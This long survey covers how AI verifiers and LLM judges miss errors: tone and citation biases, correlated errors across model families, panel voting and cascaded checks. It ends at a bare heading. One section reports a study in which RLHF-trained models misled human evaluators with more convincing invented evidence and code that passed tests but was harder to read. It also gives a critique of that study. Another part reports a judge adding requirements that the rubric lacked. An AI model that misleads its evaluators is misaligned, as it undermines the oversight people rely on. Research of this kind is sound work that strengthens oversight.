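Weaker generators gained more from verification. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A cheaper generator whose mistakes are easy to spot can therefore be nearly as useful as a better one.

The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on still missed more errors from stronger generators, though the decline in detection appears to have been less steep. Newer verifiers also have trouble with polished work, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the wrong proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*.

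### Explanations that don't help

If an error leaves no trace in the text, a verifier needs information from somewhere else. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this by measuring whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell whether its answer is right. A rater judges an answer without the explanation, and a rater then judges it with the explanation. The score is the average accuracy with the explanation across four groups of answers:

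v = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Here v_FP covers wrong answers that the rater accepted without the explanation, and v_TN covers wrong answers the rater rejected without it. For correct answers, v_FN covers those the rater rejected without the explanation, and v_TP covers those the rater accepted without it. Someone who accepts everything scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, however good the model is. Under ordinary accuracy, that person would score 90 percent if the model were right 90 percent of the time.

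The raters were three inexpensive commercial models, which judged answers to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent correctly without explanations and 80.9 percent with them, a small difference that gives no sign that the explanations helped. Agreement between the models and the students was only moderate, so some of the main results may not apply to people.

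Among seven generators, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small open models through training, including a stage of *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour the kind of response that raters prefer. On school mathematics, this stage raised the false acceptance rate for one model's hardest-to-spot errors from 28 to 40 percent. The researchers suggest that it made explanations of wrong answers more fluent, removing cues that had exposed the errors. The model may also have been making mistakes on different questions by then, so fluency might not account for the whole increase.

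One possible remedy is to remove the style from an explanation before judging it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations as numbered steps, as formal prose or in simpler language. All three versions lowered the scores on school mathematics, by up to 0.08, and had mixed effects elsewhere. The rewrites changed layout and clarity more than the confidence of the wording, so the results don't rule out a benefit from removing assertive phrases. But they suggest that making an explanation plainer won't expose an error by itself.

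Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared each explanation with other attempts at the problem and added any disagreements to the explanation. This raised the scores of three small generators by 0.02 to 0.08. The method was unreliable on factual questions, where it lowered one score by 0.07. For those questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead checked each claim in the explanation and marked those it found wrong, which raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. This gain is unsurprising because the raters in effect received a second verifier's findings.

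### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with people that seemed to show that training could make errors more convincing. The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that people would rate highly. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

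The training increased approval but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
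| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not simply making less effort.

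In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the stories. The generator therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn rewards for answers that sounded correct. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

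When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not appear in either case. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

The original study is still good evidence that people can find one model's errors much more convincing than another's, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes errors more convincing, because a developer would normally give the model the text it was supposed to answer questions about. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

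### The same answer in a different tone

A better test of tone is to keep the answer the same and change only how certain it sounds. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with 2,000 answers, adding assertive phrases such as "I am confident that" or hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Five models judged the answers with the correct answer in front of them. These are the results for three of the models on answers written by GPT-4:

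| Verifier | Wording | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 7.3% | 17.9% |
| | Assertive | 8.8% | 16.7% |
| | Hedged | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Plain | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| | Assertive | 13.5% | 8.6% |
| | Hedged | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 5.0% | 53.2% |
| | Assertive | 9.9% | 38.4% |
| | Hedged | 52.2% | 12.8% |

Assertive phrases did not make these verifiers noticeably more lenient, and they made Llama-3-8B stricter. Hedging had a larger effect, making GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B reject more answers, whether right or wrong. A confident error is therefore more likely to be accepted than a hedged one, but no more likely than one stated plainly. GPT-4-turbo, however, was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers.

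Penalizing hedged answers could change which model looks better. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent after hedges were added to the stronger model's answers. Human judges were about 87 percent accurate with all three kinds of wording. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", are close to refusals, which may partly explain why the models chose hedged answers less often.

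Newer models are less sensitive to tone. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In one test, the incorrect answer was assertive and the correct one was hedged. In another, the incorrect answer had professional formatting, with headings and equations. In a third, the incorrect answer cited invented studies and institutions. The table shows how often each model chose the incorrect answer.

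| Verifier | Assertive wording | Professional formatting | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.8% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 8.8% | 49.0% |

Yin and colleagues don't report results for unaltered pairs, so these figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway, and tone can account for at most one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.6's error rate in the first test. The questions about tone and citations came from the same benchmark, so the invented citations probably caused most of the 21.2 percent.

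### Invented authority

An invented citation changes the tone and also adds a false claim that evidence exists. A verifier with a search engine could look for the cited study, but the models in this test had only the text to judge from.

When Yin and colleagues added a prompt warning the models not to be swayed by signs of authority, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of choosing the incorrect answer fell from 21.2 to 9.4 percent, and Gemma 4's fell from 49.0 to 25.2 percent. Asking Claude to review its first choice for this bias lowered its rate only to 15.6 percent. Its review often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described the choice as unbiased. A general request to look for any bias lowered the rate only to 19.2 percent, so prompting works best when the designer already knows which bias to warn about.

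An invented citation can make a model more or less likely to accept a false claim, depending on the model. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims, then measured how often seven models gave false responses. On false claims, invented citations reduced false responses by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by up to 13.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT 5.4 mini also improved. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did worse, by up to 4.6 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 showed no significant change.

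On true claims, invented citations increased false responses for all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. If a verifier reacts the same way, a bad citation could lead it to reject a correct statement. The journal's prestige and the authors' names made almost no difference. The two studies may differ on false claims because these models judged one claim at a time, whereas those in Yin and colleagues' test compared an answer that had citations with one that had none.

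Other labels can affect a comparison. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one response as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On one dataset, this shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points and Gemini's by 16 points, always in favour of the response with the newer date. A system can avoid this by hiding dates and author names when they are irrelevant to the claim.

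The evidence given to a verifier can also be misleading. AI agents often use a program called a formatter to turn the raw results of a search or other tool into readable text. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept a false answer the same and changed only the formatter's wording. Verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 trials when the wording misrepresented the scope, completeness or certainty of the results, and in none when the wording was clear.

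The verifiers had been given a misleading description of the evidence, so this is a different problem from a bias towards confident language. In a follow-up with 46 false answers, asking the verifiers a different question did not help, and giving them the underlying facts helped only partly. Doing both eliminated the false acceptances.

These studies support removing irrelevant labels and checking that citations exist. Splitting a text into claims already removes much of its tone, but some hedges are part of the claim. "The drug may cause headaches" can be true when "the drug causes headaches" is not, so deleting every hedge would introduce errors.

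### Confident claims that go unchecked

A verifier that uses hedges to choose what to check can also skip confidently worded errors. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), for example, measures uncertainty by comparing the number of hedging words in a model's reasoning with the number of words about checking. A wrong answer reached without any hedging could easily get a low uncertainty score.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge, so a verifier that examined only hedged answers would miss three errors in four. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7 percent) than in correct ones (11.1 percent), but their AUROC for separating the two was only 0.56, where 0.5 is random guessing. When a question left out what it was referring to and the models answered anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated their assumption only 5.7 percent of the time.

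*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a similar result. A Qwen model's answers were right 80 percent of the time when they included a phrase expressing confidence, 42 percent when the phrase expressed likelihood and 28 percent when it expressed uncertainty. However, two thirds of the answers had no such phrase, and the published figures imply that these contained 73 percent of the errors. A Llama model used such phrases more often, but about 30 percent of its errors were in answers with a phrase expressing confidence.

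Adding hedges after a model has answered works only if a program can identify which answers need them. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by token probability, stated confidence or P(True), then rewrote the least certain ones to sound unsure, varying the share rewritten from none to all. Hedging every answer usually worked at least as well as hedging selected ones, and the gain over no hedging was typically below 0.02. If the rankings had been useful, hedging only some of the answers would have worked best.

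Accurate hedges can help people reject a model's errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed only on an AI model's wrong statements, which reduced people's acceptance of those statements from 59 to 34 percent and hardly changed their acceptance of correct ones. When hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors they marked fell only from 57 to 41 percent, while acceptance of correct statements they wrongly marked fell from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of the errors they missed rose from 56 to 62 percent. These changes for errors could be due to chance, but the rise, if real, would be a concern because it would mean that marking some errors makes people trust the others more.

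Signs of uncertainty do not always lead people to check more. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer, while *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which uncertainty did not make people look for more information. The effect may depend on how a system displays uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertain relationships between parts of an answer made people search the web and open links less often, and marking individual words made them agree with the AI more.

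The evidence is fairly consistent that hedges are a poor guide to errors, but these studies don't measure how many errors an automated verifier misses by relying on hedges. A verifier can reduce the risk by not treating a missing hedge as evidence that a claim is right, and by using disagreement and random checks instead.

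## Choosing a verifier that does not repeat the generator's errors

Random checks can send a confident error to a verifier, but the verifier may still accept it. Some errors are hard to detect for any verifier with the same information. If a report misstates a date that appears only in an unpublished letter, no model can find the mistake by reading the report. Other errors get through because the generator and the verifier are alike. They may have learned the same falsehood or tend to make the same reasoning mistake. A *shared error* is one that both models make, so the verifier accepts it. A different verifier may catch a shared error, but detecting an error that is hard for every verifier requires better evidence.

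A developer can partly separate these causes by giving the same wrong answers to several verifiers. If the generator and its close relatives accept an answer that other models reject, their similarity to the generator is probably the cause. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison with medical images and found that models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. If every model accepts the answer, the test can't show whether the error is hard to detect or all the models share it.

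### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs that were both wrong chose the same option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

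Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on the four-option questions and 7 on the larger set. Accuracy mattered more on the four-option questions. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 13.5 points higher, even after accounting for company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

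Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so unrelated models would agree more than 33 percent of the time. Errors in the answer key would also increase agreement, because accurate models would all choose the correct option and be marked as making the same mistake.

The 60 percent figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong. The chance that a verifier shares one of the generator's errors is

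P(same wrong answer | generator wrong) = P(verifier wrong | generator wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Suppose a weak verifier would get half of the generator's failed questions wrong and match the generator's answer on 60 percent of those, so it shares 30 percent of the generator's errors. A stronger verifier might get only 35 percent wrong but match the generator on 75 percent of those, so it shares 26 percent. The stronger verifier is the better choice here, even though its mistakes match the generator's more often. Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6 percent, for one pair of models, is closer to the product of the error rate and the match rate, which is one reason it is so much lower than 60 percent.

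Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

### Verifier gain

A verifier's accuracy doesn't show how much it helps, since a verifier that accepts everything looks accurate whenever the generator is usually right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure called *verifier gain*:

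gain = P(correct | accepted) − P(correct)

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right. One verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 82 percent of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 22 points over the generator alone. Another verifier accepts 57 of the correct answers and 32 of the wrong ones, so only 64 percent of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 4 points.

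Verifier gain estimates the improvement from letting the generator try again until the verifier accepts an answer. It can overstate that improvement, because when the generator almost never solves a problem, retrying will mostly end with the verifier accepting a wrong answer. But when Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with up to ten attempts than with three.

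The study covered 37 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. The main comparisons used the 21 models that had further training after learning to predict text. Gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. The researchers also measured similarity directly by converting each model's solutions into vectors and comparing them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

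Stronger models also accepted more of their own errors, but this doesn't prove that they favour their own work. When a model checks itself, a stronger verifier is also a stronger generator, and its errors are subtler and harder for any verifier to catch. In the tests across families, the generators stayed roughly the same as the verifier improved, and the false acceptance rate fell slightly.

Another reason self-checking brings only small gains is that some models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

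Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. A person can check a completed Sudoku by applying the rules, even if they couldn't have solved it. Checking an answer about chemistry or history usually takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a verifier from another model family may help less with the factual claims in a research report.

### How many votes a panel is worth

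Developers often ask several models to vote, hoping that their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

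If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel contains roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

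Kohli tested whether difficult sentences explained these results by grouping the pairs by how much people had disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8 percent of the shortfall, or 13.5 percent with finer groups, but people and models may find different sentences difficult. Some of the models' errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Even when at least 80 percent of people agreed on the answer, though, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes, so ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

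Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. Each judge picked the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent votes.

The table compares this panel with more capable models on 400 pairs of responses.

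| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| These six plus the five open models, one prompt each | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

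(The first majority figure is low partly because 13 percent of the votes were ties, which count as wrong.)

The three most accurate judges came from different companies, yet their errors were the most alike. They also formed the most accurate panel, even though it had only 1.4 effective votes. The number of effective votes measures how much a panel improves on its average member, so it is a poor basis for choosing a panel.

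Independence has little value if the extra judge is often wrong. The frontier and open models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. At that correlation, an open judge that is 66 percent accurate would disagree with a 92 percent accurate frontier judge on about 55 percent of the frontier judge's errors, but also on about a third of its correct verdicts. Only about one in eight disagreements would involve an error by the frontier judge.

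Hossain and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of difficulty, using the open models' mistakes to estimate how hard each pair was. The correlation between the frontier models' errors barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This suggests that the frontier models share errors that the open models don't, but faulty labels could produce the same pattern. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong, they could account for half the apparent errors of a judge that scored 92 percent, and accurate judges would share nearly all of those errors.

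### Tests in which errors overlap less

A test on the work of AI agents gave a more encouraging result. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected research reports and records of coding sessions, along with rubrics listing the requirements the work should meet. Models judged 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether the work met a requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research and 20.6 percent on coding.

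This doesn't contradict the 60 percent figure, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose two models each give 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and get 100 wrong, and 30 of those mistakes are on the same items. The same results can look very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one model's errors that the other also makes | 30% | 10% |
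| Shared errors as a share of all errors by either model | 18% | 5% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.22 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 100% | 100% |

The last row is always 100 percent for yes-or-no questions, since there is only one wrong answer. If "overlap" means the measure in the second row, then given the three models' accuracy, chance alone would produce overlaps of roughly 4 percent on research and 7 percent on coding. The actual overlaps are three to four times as high and correspond to correlations of a little over 0.2, similar to those of the small open models.

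A real difference remains, because the correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 would correspond to an overlap of about 40 percent. The tasks may explain it. The research reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400, so a judge could easily miss a relevant detail, and different models may miss different ones. The models also differed in strictness. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to reject good work by adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain, while the other two sometimes accepted bad work because they overlooked missing steps, so its mistakes would seldom match theirs.

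Peng and colleagues also removed subjective requirements and resolved disagreements between human labelers. Where such judgments remain, models can agree on the same wrong answer far more often. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing reasoning. They examined the 84 most confident errors that one model, Jev, made when rating essays, conversations and other texts on a scale. Three ordinary language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For the other model, Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

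In these cases, it is hard to tell whether models make the same error because they are similar or because the text is difficult to rate. Several people had rated the text for 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which no model could infer from the criteria, whatever its family.

A system can consult a second model only when the first is unsure, but the repeated errors limit the value of doing so. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of the same vendors' cheaper language models. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold, the best system was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. The systems often saved money but seldom made the verdicts much more accurate.

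### What repeated checks can add

A system can also run the same verifier several times and return an answer only if it passes every check. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct before any checks, and the verifier always accepts correct answers. If it accepts every wrong answer with the same probability a, and the checks are independent, a wrong answer passes all k checks with probability aᵏ. By Bayes' rule,

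P(correct | k accepts) = p / [p + (1 − p) × aᵏ]

The chance that a returned answer is wrong then falls exponentially with the number of checks. But a verifier may nearly always catch some errors and nearly always miss others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets a vary from one wrong answer to the next. The formula becomes

P(correct | k accepts) = p / [p + (1 − p) × E[aᵏ]]

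where E[aᵏ] is the average of aᵏ over the generator's wrong answers.

Suppose the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers 10 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. Then 13 percent of wrong answers pass two checks, which is the average of 0.1² and 0.5². If the verifier accepted every wrong answer at the average rate of 30 percent, only 9 percent would pass both. The difference arises because the first check removes most of the errors that are easy to catch, so most of those that reach the second check are ones the verifier accepts half the time.

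In Han's main example, half of the answers are correct before any checks, the average false acceptance rate is 30 percent, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The last column uses the same assumptions.

| Number of checks | Correct answers among those accepted, if a is constant | If a varies | False acceptance rate at the last check, if a varies |
|---|---|---|---|
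| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

If five checks are assumed to be independent, 99.8 percent of the answers they accept should be correct. Only 95.3 percent are, so the failure rate is about 20 times the predicted one. These figures come from a mathematical model, which Han tested only on synthetic data, so they illustrate the danger of assuming independence but don't estimate the failure rate of any real verifier.

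The problem is worse if the verifier has a *blind spot*, a class of errors that it almost never catches. If a share s of the wrong answers always passes, then even an unlimited number of checks can't raise the share of correct answers above

p / [p + (1 − p) × s]

With p at 0.5 and a blind spot that covers 10 percent of the wrong answers, the ceiling is 91 percent. A second verifier can raise it, depending on how much of that blind spot it shares. The ceiling rises to 99 percent if the second verifier shares 10 percent of the blind spot, but only to 94 percent if it shares 60 percent.

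Extra checks can even do harm when the verifier also rejects correct answers. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts an average of 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50 to 79 percent after five checks, then falls to 62 percent after twenty. In this example, more wrong answers than correct ones pass almost every time, so a long series of checks eventually removes correct answers faster.

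Peng and colleagues found a similar limit when testing real models, although they took a majority vote instead of requiring every check to pass. Repeating the same judge helped mainly for the first three to five votes. After that, the remaining mistakes were mostly ones the judge made consistently.

A developer can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on each of the generator's known wrong answers. If a is the average false acceptance rate and m is the share of wrong answers that pass both checks, then

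correlation = (m − a²) / [a × (1 − a)]

For example, if a is 0.30 and m is 0.153, the correlation is 0.063/0.21, or 0.3. The errors used to test the verifier must come from the generator, because a verifier that catches planted errors may still share the generator's blind spots. Two checks per answer are not enough to measure a blind spot. In Han's simulations, fifty checks could distinguish errors that always passed from errors that passed 97 percent of the time, but five barely could.

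### Using another model family

The evidence for replacing self-checks with another model is fairly good. It includes the larger gains Lu and colleagues measured across families and Jin and colleagues' comparison of models' own errors with other models' errors. The case for choosing a verifier just because it comes from a different company is weaker. In the panel of nine, judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies.

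However, the panel studies measured whether two judges misjudge the same text, which another model or person usually wrote. This is slightly different from whether a verifier will catch the generator's errors, because two models could make similar mistakes when judging text but different ones when writing it.

A developer can test whether a candidate verifier repeats the generator's errors by collecting the generator's past errors and measuring how many the candidate accepts. Suppose one model accepts 25 percent of the errors in a public benchmark but 60 percent of the generator's own errors, while another accepts 35 percent of the benchmark errors and 40 percent of the generator's. The second is the better verifier for this generator if both models reject correct outputs at similar rates.

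### Retrieved evidence

A verifier from another model family may have learned the same false or outdated information as the generator. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it, an example of the *generation-verification gap*. When training continued on unrelated facts, they also retained the ability to recognise the earlier facts better than the ability to state them.

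GPT-5.4 was also better at checking real basketball scores than at recalling them. When Davidson and colleagues asked it for the scores of games from around 2013, it answered correctly about half of the time. When it was given scores to check, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. A model can therefore be useful for checking facts that it can't reliably recall. However, the wrong scores were altered versions of the real ones, and the model might find its own mistakes harder to reject.

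Outdated facts caused more trouble. Models trained on a new answer to a question stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both as correct. Frontier models made related mistakes about the weekly Billboard song charts, where they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A verifier that relies on memory could therefore accept last year's figure in a report about this year.

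A verifier from a different company may still repeat the generator's errors. On questions about share prices, Google's and OpenAI's models were both more than 90 percent accurate, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. A dated source can settle such a question even if every model gives the wrong price.

Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, and they point out that models increasingly write the pages a search might return. The verifier also has to choose among the retrieved documents. If it reads only the generator's notes, or finds the same mistaken web page the generator used, it can repeat the error and cite a source for it.

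### Running code

A program can check some claims by recalculating them. For example, a short program could recompute the reliability coefficient of 0.974 from the students' individual responses, if the researchers had published them. The result would not depend on what any language model had learned about the study.

But someone still has to tell the program what to calculate. If the verifier selects the columns for the wrong questionnaire, the program will return 0.974 and appear to confirm the error. Tests that agents write for their own software have the same weakness, because they can repeat the agent's misreading of the requirements. Having a different model write the tests from the original instructions, without seeing the solution, could reduce this risk.

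### Formal proofs

A program called a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Unlike the language models that graded written proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, it can't accept a faulty step just because the step sounds convincing.

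Formal proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects language models to greatly reduce this work, so people can verify far more software.

A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they run a single thread and their inputs stay below a set size. The library could still return a wrong result, and a larger input could still cause a crash.

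If a model writes the property as well as the proof, it can misread the requirement and produce a valid proof of the wrong property. A person or another model still has to check that the property matches what people want from the software. Many claims in a research report have no useful formal version. A proof checker could confirm the arithmetic behind a reliability coefficient, but it couldn't establish which questionnaire the students filled in.

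## Measuring what the verifier missed

A developer can count the claims a verifier rejected, but not the wrong claims it accepted, because the system has recorded those as correct. Every statistic calculated from the verdicts leaves out these errors too. If a verifier starts accepting more errors, its rejections fall and the output appears to improve.

### A steady 3 percent

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this gap in a *cascade*, a system in which a cheap model answers every question and a more expensive one answers again whenever a verifier rejects the first answer. The study used mathematics problems whose answers were known but hidden from the verifier.

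Qwen2.5-7B solved school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained Qwen on replacement answers to the problems where the verifier had rejected its work. The verifier's figures put the error rate among answers that reached users at about 3 percent in every round. Measured against the answer key, the rate was 14 to 32 percent with training and about 13 percent even without it. The training had made Qwen worse, but the verifier's figures did not show this.

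The false acceptance rate depended on both the generator and the verifier. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it rose from 12 percent for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters to 55 percent for one with 14 billion, with no clear difference among the three largest generators. On harder problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 percent of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 only about 5 percent. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46 percent of all answers although only 39 percent were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15 percent of the correct ones. Each rejection sends the question to the expensive model, so using the stronger verifier removes much of the saving.

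Each training result comes from a single run, so another run might not reach 32 percent. But the gap between 3 percent and even the lowest true figure is probably too large to be due to chance. The generators were small and all the problems were mathematical, so the exact rates may not apply to research reports.

No calculation on the verdicts alone can close the gap. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among answers that a system releases without review:

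error rate among unreviewed = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the share of all answers that are wrong, R is the share of those errors selected for review, and b is the share of answers reviewed. In the earlier report with 40 claims and 4 errors, if the ten claims checked include three of the errors, one error remains among the 30 unchecked claims. The error rate among those claims is 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.75, or 3.3 percent. Finding either π or R requires evidence from outside the system.

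### Tasks with hidden answers

Rajput and colleagues hid an answer key from the verifier. This method can measure both of the verifier's error rates on mistakes the generator really made. It works only where someone can establish the right answers independently, and a verifier that does well on those tasks may do worse on others.

A developer without an answer key can sometimes build a stricter test. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *KernelAudit* for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. They took kernels that existing validators had judged, tested them on more inputs, traced whether each one had handed its work to a forbidden library, and checked whether its reported speed covered the whole computation. Of the accepted kernels on which the audit reached a verdict, 51.7 to 66.9 percent failed, depending on which validator had accepted them.

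That figure is easy to confuse with a false acceptance rate. Suppose a validator accepts 4 correct programs and 6 of 100 wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate is 6 percent, but 60 percent of what it accepts is wrong. Li and colleagues' collection also included kernels built as test cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

### Planted errors

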